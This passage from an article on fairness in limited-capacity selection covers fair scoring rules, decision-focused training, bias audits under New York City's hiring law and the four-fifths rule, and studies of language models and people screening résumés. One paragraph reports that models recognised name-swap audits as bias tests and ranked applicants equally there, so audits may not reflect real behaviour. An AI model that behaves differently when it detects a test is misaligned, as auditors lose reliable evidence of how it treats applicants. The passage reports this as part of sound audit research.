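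Earlier work by Chzhen and colleagues had found the most accurate predictor whose scores have the same distribution in both groups. Let u be an applicant's percentile within their own group and ρ the share of the population in group B. The fair score is

ρ × (performance at percentile u in group B) + (1 − ρ) × (performance at percentile u in group A)

The equalised scores of the eight applicants follow this formula, with ρ = 1/2. An employer who hires the person with the highest fair score therefore hires the person with the highest percentile within their own group.

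In Zhu and Ryzhov's counterexample, performance is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in group A, and between 0.375 and 0.625 in group B. One person applies from each group. Hiring by fair score gives an expected performance of 29/48, or about 0.604. If the employer instead hires the group A applicant when that person's performance is above 0.5, and the group B applicant otherwise, the expected performance is 0.625, and each applicant still has an even chance of the job.

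In this example, the employer could do better still by hiring the stronger applicant. That also gives each applicant an even chance, and the expected performance is about 0.628. Choosing at random would give 0.5, so an employer who uses the fair scores loses almost a fifth of the possible gain over random choice without making the selection any fairer.

A percentile doesn't show how far ahead someone is. An applicant at the 80th percentile of group B has a performance of 0.575, and one at the 70th percentile of group A has 0.7, but the fair scores rank the group B applicant first.

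The best fair rule compares the strongest applicant from each group. Let R_a and R_b be their expected performances, and K_b the number of applicants from group B. The employer hires the applicant from group B when

R_b − R_a ≥ q

and sets q so that this happens with probability K_b / K. If two of ten applicants come from group B, that group gets the job in the 20% of such pools where its best applicant compares most favourably with group A's. The value of q can be negative, so the person hired may be somewhat weaker than the best applicant from the other group.

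This improvement depends on filling few places at a time. When an employer fills one job at a time, fairness concerns each group's chances over many vacancies, so the employer can give each group the vacancies for which its applicants are strongest. If an employer must fill 100 jobs from 1,000 applicants and select both groups at the same rate, its best option is to take the top tenth of each group, which is almost exactly what ranking by percentile does.

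Zhu and Ryzhov also tested their rule against two published training penalties. In a simulation with ten applicants per job, 15% of applicants belonged to a minority with the same average performance as the majority but a smaller spread. With no penalty, the minority got 9.9% of the jobs. With either penalty, it got about 10%, at fairness weights from 0.0001 to 10,000. One of the penalties targets the difference between the groups' average errors, which was close to zero from the start. Zhu and Ryzhov's rule gave the minority 15% of the jobs and kept 99.76% of the performance.

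They then used the grades of 22,337 American law students, with 30 applicants per place. Black and Hispanic students made up 6.4% of the population, and the other methods selected them very rarely, if at all. The new rule selected them in proportion to their share of the population and kept 90% of the performance. Without a fairness rule, women got 40% of the places, though they made up 43.8% of the students. Correcting this barely reduced performance.

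Zhu and Ryzhov prove that, with limited data, the only rules sure to meet the fairness condition exactly are those that ignore the candidates' qualifications. The chance that their estimated rule departs from the ideal one shrinks with the square root of the number of past records, and no other method makes it shrink faster in the worst case. Like group-specific cutoffs, the rule depends on each applicant's group, so many American employers could not use it.

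### Training on the decision

Decision-focused training optimises a predictor for the decisions that follow from its predictions. Wang and Chen (2026), in *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*, apply it to dividing a limited resource between groups. They start from a simplified case in which neither a fair predictor nor a fair allocation rule is enough by itself.

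Suppose an organisation has 100 units of a resource. Each unit brings a benefit of 3 if it goes to an advantaged group and 2 if it goes to a disadvantaged group, but a predictor trained on biased records estimates the disadvantaged group's benefit at only 1. A rule that equalises total predicted benefits gives 25 units to the advantaged group and 75 to the disadvantaged group. The true total benefits are then 75 and 150, which is unfair to the advantaged group. If the organisation corrects the predictor but allocates the units to maximise total benefit, the advantaged group gets all 100. The two groups benefit equally only if the organisation uses both the corrected predictor and the equalising rule. The advantaged group then gets 40 units and the disadvantaged group gets 60, for a benefit of 120 each.

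Real predictors always make some errors, so the modeller has to know which ones harm the allocation. Decision regret measures this. Let r be the true benefits, r̂ the predicted ones, d*(r̂) the allocation that looks best given the predictions, and W a score for how good an allocation is. Then

regret = W(d*(r); r) − W(d*(r̂); r)

Both allocations count at their true benefits. If the predictions lead to the best allocation, regret is zero, however wrong they are.

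For W, Wang and Chen use α-fairness, a family of scores that runs from total benefit (α = 0) to the Rawlsian concern for whoever benefits least (α very large). With α at 2, the setting for most of their results, and uᵢ as the benefit to person i,

W = −Σ 1/uᵢ

They train the predictor to minimise

regret + μ × squared error + λ × disparity

where μ and λ are weights. With two groups, the disparity is half the difference between the groups' mean squared errors.

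Their health-care experiment uses 48,784 patients from the study of cost and medical need, 11.4% of them Black. For each patient, the researchers constructed a benefit from care, based half on the number of chronic conditions and half on avoidable medical costs. The predictor estimates this benefit from 147 other facts about the patient. The allocation then divides a budget among 5,000 patients at a time. The table gives regret as a share of the best possible score for a linear model and a neural network with two layers of 64 units. The last two columns are for the network.

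| Trained to reduce | Regret, linear model | Regret, network | Disparity | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.193 | 0.139 | 21.2 | 118.9 |
| Squared error and disparity | 0.179 | 0.142 | 20.6 | 122.6 |
| Regret | 0.229 | 0.129 | 71.0 | 270.3 |
| Regret and disparity | 0.132 | 0.129 | 27.2 | 144.5 |
| Regret and squared error | 0.130 | 0.129 | 27.3 | 129.5 |
| All three | 0.131 | 0.130 | 25.3 | 126.8 |

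Training on regret as well as squared error lowers the linear model's regret by a third, but the network's by only 7%. The network predicts benefits well enough that its remaining errors do little harm to the allocation.

Training on regret alone gives poor predictions, and in the linear model it also gives poor decisions. The predictions are poor partly because doubling every predicted benefit leaves the allocation unchanged when α is 2, so regret doesn't keep the predictions on the right scale. Adding either squared error or disparity to the formula mostly solves this problem. When the formula already includes regret and squared error, adding disparity makes almost no difference here.

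The disparity term matters more when the groups are less alike. In a simulation with three resources, Wang and Chen varied how far apart the groups' average benefits were and how noisy the disadvantaged group's data were. With no imbalance, adding the disparity term to squared error left the disparity at 0.042. At the highest imbalance, it reduced the disparity from 0.311 to 0.174. At every level of imbalance, the differences in regret between training methods were small and within the variation between runs.

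The benefit of training on regret also depends on the allocation rule. The benefit disappeared with the network and α at 0.5 or 1.5, and some of the decision-focused methods did worse than ordinary training. The extreme case of a single budget and α at exactly 1 helps explain why. The best allocation then spends the same amount on every patient whatever their predicted benefit, so better predictions can't improve it. Joint training therefore adds little when the predictor is already good, or when the decision responds only weakly to the scores.

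All of these benefits are artificial, and the experiments divide a resource instead of selecting people. Every patient gets some care, so there is no cutoff. Standard training improves a predictor through many small adjustments. When places can't be divided, most of these adjustments leave the selection unchanged, so the selection can't be used to tell which adjustments are improvements.

In *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replace the sharp cutoff with a gradual one during training. They fix the number of places K in advance and estimate the score of the candidate ranked K + 1. Candidates well above that score count almost fully in the fairness penalty, and those well below it barely count. The penalty compares how much exposure the two groups get in the top K, where a higher score brings more exposure. In tests on film ratings, with K at 50, 100 and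 200, the method gave better rankings than existing methods at the same level of unfairness. The groups were types of film, such as horror films and all others, so the results are weak evidence about selecting people. Exposure is also a poor measure when everyone selected gets the same thing, because it still gives more weight to those with higher scores.

### Predictions that hold among the people selected

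A predictor can be right on average about a person and still be wrong whenever that person is selected. Suppose a delivery firm offers one extra shift a day to either Ana or Ben, and predicts each one's chance of finishing on time. Easy and hard days are equally common:

| | Ana's score | Ana's true chance | Ben's score | Ben's true chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy day | 50% | 70% | 60% | 60% |
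| Hard day | 50% | 30% | 40% | 40% |

Ana's score is calibrated, because she would finish on time on half of all days. But the firm picks her only on hard days, when her score is 20 points too high, and passes her over on easy days, when it is 20 points too low. It chooses the wrong person every day, so 45% of its shifts finish on time, although 55% could.

Ordinary calibration would be enough if the firm selected everyone above a fixed cutoff, because selection would then depend only on a person's own score. When places are limited, selection also depends on other candidates' scores, which can contain information that the person's own score leaves out.

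*Unbiased Sequential Prediction for Fairness in Predictions-to-Decisions Pipelines* offers a method for repeated selections of this kind. With pᵢ as candidate i's predicted chance of success and yᵢ as the outcome, it aims for

average of (pᵢ − yᵢ) = 0 over the days when i is selected

average of (pᵢ − yᵢ) = 0 over the days when i is not selected

Candidates then know that the predictor doesn't systematically underrate them when they aren't selected, or overrate their rivals when those rivals are selected. Ana's constant score of 50% fails both conditions.

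A stricter form of calibration would also detect the problem, by requiring the predictions to be right on average for every combination of the candidates' scores. But with 20 candidates and scores rounded to ten levels, there are 10²⁰ combinations, and most will never occur. The two conditions above add up to only 40 requirements for 20 candidates.

*High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023) provides the underlying theory. It proves that its algorithm can meet any reasonably small set of such conditions, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. Apart from a slowly growing factor, the remaining bias shrinks with the square root of the number of days to which a condition applies. The guarantee is therefore about twice as tight for someone selected on 400 days as for someone selected on 100, and it is almost meaningless for someone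 selected only twice.

The guarantee assumes that outcomes become known for everyone. The delivery firm never finds out how Ana would have done on the days it chose Ben, which is the problem of selective labels again. The method suits cases where outcomes become known regardless of the decision, such as predicting which patients will fall ill.

Most job applicants apply only once, so conditions about individuals would not help them. In principle, an organisation could instead require the scores to be right on average among the selected members of each group. That would remove the kind of disparity that Osei found remained after predictions were constrained, because that disparity consists of errors about the people selected. It would not make selection rates more equal, since even exact scores don't do that for the eight applicants.

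### Choosing by what is known about capacity

How much an organisation knows about its capacity before training rules out some of these methods:

| Known in advance | Suitable approach |
|---|---|
| The number of places, with the whole pool in view | Train for accuracy, calibrate within groups and apply the chosen selection rule |
| The number of places, but the decision may not use group membership | Penalise disparities among that number of top candidates |
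| A range for the cutoff | Penalise differences within the top share of each group |
| Nothing, or several users with different capacities | Train for accuracy and report each group's full distribution of scores |
| One place at a time, over many vacancies | Compare the best candidates from each group, where the law allows it |
| A divisible budget and a settled allocation rule | Train on regret and squared error together |

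An organisation that knows its capacity only as a range should base the penalised share on the largest capacity it might have, because the scores may be very unequal just below the penalised share. If capacity could be anywhere between 10% and 25% of the pool, the penalty should cover the top 25%. As the range widens, the method becomes more like whole-pool equalising and loses its advantage. Whole-pool equalising makes sense only if everyone who will use the scores wants equal selection rates at every cutoff.

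When the number of places is known and the organisation wants one formula that it can publish, it can also search for suitable weights. *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (Cai, 2026) gives the example of a university that admits 500 students on an equally weighted sum of school grades and test scores. The formula would admit 150 women and 30 Black students, but the university wants at least 200 and 50. An algorithm looks for the weights closest to the original ones that meet both targets, such as 0.54 for grades and 0.46 for test scores. If no weights in the permitted range work, the university has to reconsider the range or the targets. With many protected groups, the search can become impractical even when the formula uses only two attributes, partly because there may be many ways to break ties at the cutoff.

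Cai presents a single formula as legally safer than different criteria for different groups. This legal advantage seems less certain if the university picks the weights after seeing who would get in, so it should at least choose them using an earlier year's applicants.

Before adopting any of these methods, an organisation should train an ordinary accurate predictor and compare it with the method on a past pool, at several plausible capacities. In the hiring simulation, two fairness penalties made almost no difference to who got the jobs. In the health-care experiment, replacing the linear model with the network reduced the regret of ordinary training by more than a quarter, without any fairness term.

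## Auditing selections instead of scores

An organisation needs to check how its predictor and selection rule work together. A bias audit checks whether a tool treats groups differently, but many audits compare only the groups' scores, usually their averages. The eight-candidate pool shows that selection can be completely lopsided even when the groups have equal average scores, but the example is invented, so it can't show whether this matters with real models.

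Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) tested this in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, using ten large language models (general-purpose models that read and write text) from 2023 and 2024.

In the résumé task, each model judged whether a candidate was a good fit for one of four jobs. A candidate's score was the probability the model gave to "Yes". Each job had six résumés, ranging from strong to weak, and the researchers added names typical of eight groups, defined by sex and race. Each pool contained one candidate from each group, and the highest-scoring candidates got the places. The researchers simulated 1,800 rounds of selection.

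In the essay task, the models graded English essays from 1 to 5. The writers were native speakers and students from ten Asian countries and territories. The task ran for 1,200 rounds, with ten essays in each pool.

The researchers then compared each group with white men or native speakers. They calculated four bias measures from the scores, and checked how closely each one tracked the real gaps in the simulated selections. A correlation of 1 would mean that the measure predicted the gaps perfectly:

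| Bias measure | Résumés, selection rates | Résumés, qualified candidates only | Essays, selection rates | Essays, qualified candidates only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score gap | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Earth mover's distance is another name for the Wasserstein distance, and Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how little two distributions overlap. All four measures tracked the gaps in selection rates well for essays, but only rank-biserial correlation did for résumés. The average score gap's correlation for résumés stayed between 0.13 and 0.19, even with up to five places per pool.

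Cyberey and colleagues think the shape of the score distributions may explain the difference between the tasks. Essay scores were fairly symmetrical, while résumé scores had a long tail of very low values and more extreme outliers, which change a group's average without affecting who ranks highest. For example, if group A's scores are 0.97, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.21, and group B's are 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.42, both groups average 0.78, but the three highest-ranked candidates are all from group A.

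When the researchers ranked the ten models by fairness on the résumé task, the three common measures tended to put more biased models nearer the fair end. They also understated the harm to white women. An organisation that picked the model with the smallest average score gap could therefore end up with one of the less fair ones.

### What rank-biserial correlation misses

To calculate rank-biserial correlation, one compares every member of group A with every member of group B. If f is the share of these pairs in which the member of group A scores higher, and u is the share in which the member of group B does,

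RB = f − u

The result ranges from −1 to 1, and zero means that the two groups win equally often. In the example with equal averages of 0.78, group A wins 12 of the 16 comparisons, so RB is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Group A's one very low score counts as four lost comparisons, no matter how low it is.

In the eight-candidate pool, each group wins eight of the 16 comparisons. RB is therefore zero, even though group A gets both places. The measure fails here because it depends on the whole ranking. If there are no ties,

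RB = 2 × (selection rate of A − selection rate of B, averaged over every possible number of places)

In that pool, group A's selection rate is 25, 50 and 25 percentage points higher than group B's when there are one, two and three places. Group B's rate is higher by the same amounts when there are five, six and seven places, so the average difference is zero. RB is also zero in the earlier example, where the two groups are equally good but more is known about one than the other. In that example, one group's selection rate is three times the other's at a capacity of 10%.

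The strong results for résumés are probably partly due to the experiment's design. Every group had the same set of résumés, so the groups differed only in how the models responded to names. If a name raises or lowers most scores a little, one group will be ahead at nearly every capacity, and RB will detect it. Real groups can also differ in the spread of their scores. RB is a better summary than the average score gap when nobody knows the capacity, but an auditor who does know it should measure the selection itself.

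### New York City's test at the median

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which has applied since July 2023, is one of the first laws to require audits of hiring software. Employers may use an automated tool that largely decides who gets hired or promoted only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts separately.

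If the tool selects candidates or sorts them into categories, the auditor reports each group's selection rate. If it scores them, *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, in the Rules of the City of New York, instead requires a "scoring rate," the share of the group that scores above the median for all applicants. In both cases, the auditor calculates impact ratios from these rates.

An auditor can use the median without knowing any employer's cutoff, but the audit then measures selection by an employer who lets half of all applicants through. The table shows results for two tools at stricter cutoffs, for two groups of equal size with normally distributed scores. Tool 1 gives both groups the same average, but its predictions have a spread of 0.8 in one group and 0.5 in the other, as in the example of unequal knowledge. Tool 2 has the same spread in both groups, but one group's average is lower by a fifth of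 that spread.

| Share of applicants selected | Impact ratio, tool 1 | Impact ratio, tool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the city's test) | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 20% | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.59 |

Both tools are above the usual 0.8 benchmark when the cutoff is the median, and both fall below it when fewer than about a third of applicants are selected. At the top 10%, tool 1 selects one group at a third of the other's rate, although its published audit would show perfect equality. Tool 2 shows that the problem can occur even when the groups have equal spreads, because a small difference in averages has a larger proportional effect on the share of a group above a high cutoff than on the share above the median.

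The city's calculation is only a minimum, so an auditor can add selection rates at the employer's actual cutoff. Employers should ask for these rates, because the cutoff is often the main difference between how two employers use the same tool.

### The four-fifths rule and small numbers

The 0.8 benchmark comes from U.S. federal employment guidelines. Under the four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". An employer can fall below 0.8 lawfully or break the law with a higher ratio. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the commission, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question for any screening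 method is whether it measures what the job requires.

The rule is lenient when most people pass. If 98% of one group and 80% of another pass a screening test, the ratio of their pass rates is 0.82, although members of the second group are ten times as likely to fail.

It is also unreliable when few people are selected. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places, 500 from each group, and 55 places go to group A and 45 to group B. The selection rates are 11% and 9%, so the impact ratio is 0.82. Let x be the number selected from a group and n the number who applied. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the ratio R is

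R × e^(±1.96 × SE), where SE = √(1/x_a − 1/n_a + 1/x_b − 1/n_b)

SE is 0.19 here, and the interval runs from 0.56 to 1.19, so the audit is consistent both with a tool that selects group B at little more than half of group A's rate and with one that favours group B. With ten times as many applicants and places, and the same selection rates, the interval would run from 0.73 to 0.92, which still includes the benchmark.

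A single result above or below 0.8 is therefore weak evidence of whether a tool treats groups alike. If the tool in this example treated the groups exactly alike, chance alone would push one group's ratio below 0.8 in about a quarter of such selections. If the true ratio were 0.7, the observed ratio would still reach 0.8 in about a quarter of them.

New York's rules contain an example with far smaller groups. An employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and the audit splits them by both sex and race. Two of the resulting groups have only four members. In one of them, two people score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 0.67. If a third had, the ratio would have been 1.00. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but four people are 2.4% of this pool.

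In the same example, a group of 20 white men has a ratio of 0.47 and a group of 12 Asian women has a ratio of 0.33. The employer could publish these figures and keep using the tool, because the law requires an audit but sets no pass mark.

### How the law has worked

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for audits that employers had published by November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, although nearly all of those companies use software to manage applications. Employers largely decide for themselves whether a tool falls under the law, so a missing audit may mean either that the employer broke the law or that the law didn't apply. An earlier study by Wright and colleagues called this ambiguity "null compliance".

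About 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. But readers can learn little about an employer from many of the published figures. The law allows an auditor to combine data from several employers, who may use different cutoffs for different jobs. Some companies seem to have published results from the same underlying analysis. When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data, and some used random numbers in place of the tool's scores.

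Missing information about applicants is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several they outnumbered those who did. To find out how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues supposed that all x unidentified applicants belonged to one group. If n known members of the group applied and s of them were selected, the group's true selection rate lies between

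s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

Suppose 50 of a group's 100 known applicants were selected, another 50 applicants are unidentified, and the highest group's selection rate is 55%. The published impact ratio is 0.91, but if all the unidentified applicants belong to this group, the true ratio could be anything from 0.61 to 1.21, depending on how many of them were selected. Among the published ratios for which this calculation was possible, 70% could have been below 0.8. The unidentified applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, however, and assuming instead that they were distributed like the others lowers that share to 28%.

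New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law up to June 2025 and judged its system "ineffective". According to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. When the staff called the city's hotline about hiring tools as a test, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

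The department agreed to most of the recommendations, and it now has more money and staff. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), its advice to clients, the law firm WilmerHale says algorithmic decision-making was an early priority for the new commissioner and expects more aggressive enforcement. Better enforcement would produce more audits with fewer mistakes, but the audits would still calculate impact ratios at the median score. An employer that selects the top 10% could therefore comply fully without learning the impact ratio of its own selections.

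### Audits of language models in hiring

Employers increasingly use language models to read applications, and the legal risk is growing. In June 2026 a federal judge ruled that Workday, whose screening software many large companies use, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants.

In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a common hiring setup where one model picks the résumés that best match a job advertisement and another summarises them for recruiters. They tested four matching models on 154 advertisements, using 525 artificial résumés and 1,175 public ones. The models turn each text into a list of numbers and rank résumés by how close their numbers are to the advertisement's.

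To test how stable the shortlists were, the researchers changed the first name on each of the top five résumés for each advertisement to one typical of another sex or race, then checked whether the résumé stayed in the top five. On average, about 46% dropped out. Even when the shortlist had 100 places, more than 12% dropped out with every model.

This is weaker evidence of discrimination than it looks, because changing a name to another from the same group had about as much effect. Replacing line breaks with spaces also removed 73% of one model's top five. Much of the problem was therefore unstable rankings, partly because the artificial résumés were so alike that tiny changes in score could reorder them.

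A change that alters selections more in one direction than in the other is better evidence of bias. One model dropped 63% of its top five when male names became female, but only 28% when female names became male. The favoured group also varied by model, with white women most often the largest group in one model's top 10% and white men in another's.

The study also shows how much the result of a statistical test depends on the amount of data. The researchers tested whether the four groups' shares of the top places differed by more than chance would explain. On average across the models, they found such a difference for under 4% of individual advertisements. When they combined the results for all advertisements in the same occupation, they found it for about 31% of occupations. They attribute the increase mainly to the larger samples, not to a change in how the models ranked people.

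Few audits of 2026 models report who would be selected when places are limited. Most measure something close to it:

| Audit | What it measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no to an interview, one résumé at a time | Since 2024, no gap or a small one in favour of Black candidates |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Ratings, yes-or-no decisions and average rank among four | No reliable difference between groups |
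| *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* | Choices between two equally qualified people | Women selected more often than men |
| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimates, suggested jobs and written reasons | Higher salaries for men |

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 from 2023, approved applications with white-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. No later model significantly favoured white-sounding names, and several favoured Black-sounding ones, by up to 3 points. This is good evidence that older findings about bias may not apply to newer models. But the models assessed each application separately and could approve all of them. The study doesn't cover how an employer with ten places would then choose among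 the approved applicants.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, to judge applications for jobs, loans and urgent medical care. None of 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference between groups. In hiring, additional tests ruled out even a small average penalty in the rankings. But an average rank has the same weakness as an average score, because a group can rank in the middle on average and still rarely come first.

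Their results also show how an audit can go wrong. When four applications differed only in the name or only in a hobby, the models ranked them equal every time and usually identified the request as a test of bias. Such a test can't show how a model would rank people in a real pool. So the researchers also used pools of applications that differed in quality, which the models rarely identified as tests. In these pools, the advantage of being listed first was at least as large as any difference between groups, although the data couldn't establish that it was larger.

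*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports selections, but only between two people at a time. Its results changed with the model, the job and whether the model could choose neither candidate. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found that five older models estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for men than for women with the same work history. Part of that gap came from stereotyped descriptions that the researchers had added to the résumés, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The same models suggested jobs that were only slightly more managerial for men than for women, so how biased a model looks can depend on the task. An employer can't assume that any of these results will hold for its own selection.

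### An audit procedure

To audit selections, the auditor should take complete sets of past applicants for the same kind of job and keep each set together, because the cutoff depends on who else applied. Before looking at any results, the auditor and the organisation should agree on the planned number of places, the groups to compare and the smallest disparity that would stop them using the tool.

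The auditor then runs the tool exactly as staff will use it, with the same version, instructions and format. This matters particularly for language models. Keita and colleagues cite a study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic details about the employer and the job. If the tool sees several candidates at once, the auditor should shuffle their order and run the tool repeatedly.

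Next, the auditor applies the real selection rule and reports the number selected, the selection rate and the impact ratio for each group, with confidence intervals. The report should cover capacities from about half to twice the planned one. If tool 1 in the earlier table were planned to select the top 10%, its impact ratios over that range would run from 0.17 to 0.57. To see how much the results could vary by chance, the auditor can draw thousands of new pools at random from the past applicants, allowing repeats, and repeat the selection in each. Resampling can't make up for a group with very few members, so the auditor should state when there are too few people to support a conclusion.

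Selection rates don't show whether the tool finds qualified people equally well in both groups. For that, the auditor needs to know how many qualified people it rejected. Assessors who don't know the scores or the applicants' groups can judge everyone selected and a random sample of those rejected. Suppose they do this for the selection with 55 and 45 places, and sample one in five of the rejected applicants:

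| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected, and qualified among them | 55 and 44 | 45 and 36 |
| Rejected applicants sampled, and qualified among them | 89 and 9 | 91 and 14 |
| Estimated qualified people among all those rejected | 45 | 70 |
| Estimated selection rate of qualified people | 44 of 89 (49%) | 36 of 106 (34%) |

The impact ratio was 0.82 among all applicants but only 0.69 among qualified ones. An audit of only the selected candidates would miss this gap, because they are equally good in both groups. The selection rates for qualified applicants are rough estimates, with 95% intervals of about 39% to 69% for group A and 26% to 47% for group B, so the sensible response is to assess more of the rejected applicants before drawing a conclusion. The assessors' judgements also need checking, since the assessors may share the biases of the people who labelled the training data.

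The auditor should then examine the marginal candidates, perhaps the 20 just above the cutoff and the 20 just below. The auditor can change names, layout or list order one at a time to see how many decisions depend on things that shouldn't matter, then count the changes in each direction and compare them with the effect of swapping names within a group. If many decisions change but neither group loses more than the other, the tool is unreliable near the cutoff, and the organisation could assess these candidates again or draw lots among them. If one group loses more often, the tool is probably biased as well. Reading the applications may show why, for instance if the tool penalises a career break or a qualification from another country.

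Finally, the auditor should test the audit itself. Vohra and Ravikiran added disparities of known size to some of their data, and their method reliably detected the larger ones but not the smallest. An auditor can likewise lower one group's scores until its true impact ratio is 0.7, then repeat the procedure. If the audit often fails to detect this change, it can't support a claim that the tool is fair. The auditor should also run the audit on applicants divided into two groups at random, since any apparent disparity between those groups must be due to chance.

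## Testing the procedure with real staff and real cases

An audit can show whom a tool would select, but in many organisations staff make the final decision. Suppose 1,000 people, 500 from each of two groups, apply for 200 interviews, and the tool recommends 100 from each group. Staff accept 90 of the people recommended from group A and 70 from group B. They fill the other 40 places with people the tool didn't recommend, 30 from group A and 10 from group B. Group A ends up with 120 interviews and group B with 80, so the impact ratio drops from 1 to 0.67, even though staff followed the tool's recommendations for 160 of the 200 places.

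A group's final selection rate is

R = r × a + (1 − r) × b

where r is the share of the group that the tool recommends, a is the share of those people whom staff select, and b is the share of everyone else whom staff select. Here r is 20% in both groups, but a is 90% in group A and 70% in group B, and b is 7.5% and 2.5%. An audit of the tool measures only r. Staff can also close a gap in r, if their overrides favour the group that the tool disadvantages.

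Staff may override the tool more often in favour of a group they prefer, or trust its advice more when it confirms what they already believed about a group. Seeing a score can also change how much weight people give to what it measures. A judge who used to balance a defendant's risk against age and family may think mostly about risk once a score appears. If that judge used to detain people above a 40% risk and now detains them above 30%, everyone in between is now detained too, and most of them come from whichever group has more people in that range.

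### Experiments on people using scores

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online participants to predict defendants' behaviour. Seeing a risk score led participants to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants. In their 2021 experiment on pretrial release, participants who saw a score became more sensitive to risk, which slightly widened the racial gap in detention. The participants were members of the public, and judges might behave differently.

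In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) tested whether employers choose more women when a fairer ranking places women higher. They had 1,079 online participants act as employers, using data from TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. The jobs were shopping, event staffing and help with moving house. For each job, a participant saw ten candidates, seven men and three women, and picked four. The candidates appeared in TaskRabbit's own order, in random order, or in an order that aimed to give women 42% of the top positions, their share of the site's workers.

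Participants generally chose more women from the adjusted ranking. The adjustment helped less when participants had a persistent preference for one gender in that job, and more when the women's profiles resembled the men's. In one set of candidates, the men had completed up to 634 tasks and the women at most 141, a difference that participants could still see when the women were ranked higher. Some participants also reported that they had knowingly discriminated against a group in one job and made up for it in another, so anyone who checked only one job could misjudge them.

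A more recent experiment shows how closely people can follow biased advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 online participants to screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, a participant had four minutes to pick three of five men for interview. Two were white, and two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The researchers had checked that these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so anyone who avoided him had to pick both men from one pair and only one from the other. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control their bias, and based the moderate levels of bias on how real language models behave.

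| AI recommendations | White candidates favoured, high-status jobs | White candidates favoured, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Mostly other candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only other candidates | 9% | 14% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from its recommendations, which favoured white candidates for high-status jobs about 74% or 26% of the time, depending on the direction of the bias. Scepticism about the AI's advice gave limited protection against its influence. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, participants who called its advice poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates than when they had no advice.

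Some participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before screening candidates, much as employees do in bias training. They seemed to choose candidates who went against the stereotype about 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence for bias training.

The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants gave up nothing by following the AI. The experiment therefore shows how people break ties, but not that they would pass over a much better candidate to follow the AI. This still matters for selection, because candidates near the cutoff are often nearly tied.

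### Recruiters who corrected the tool

Professional recruiters in Denmark narrowed a gap by departing from an AI's suggestions. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. A recommender system listed 100 candidates for each vacancy. The recruiter could look through the list and then search the database, or only search. Search results hid candidates' names, photos and gender.

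The table divides the rate at which women in the database reached each stage by the rate for men:

| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Highest-ranked by the AI, as many as recruiters contacted | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who used the list | 0.85 |
| Of these, found on the list | 0.79 |
| Of these, found in later searches | 0.88 |

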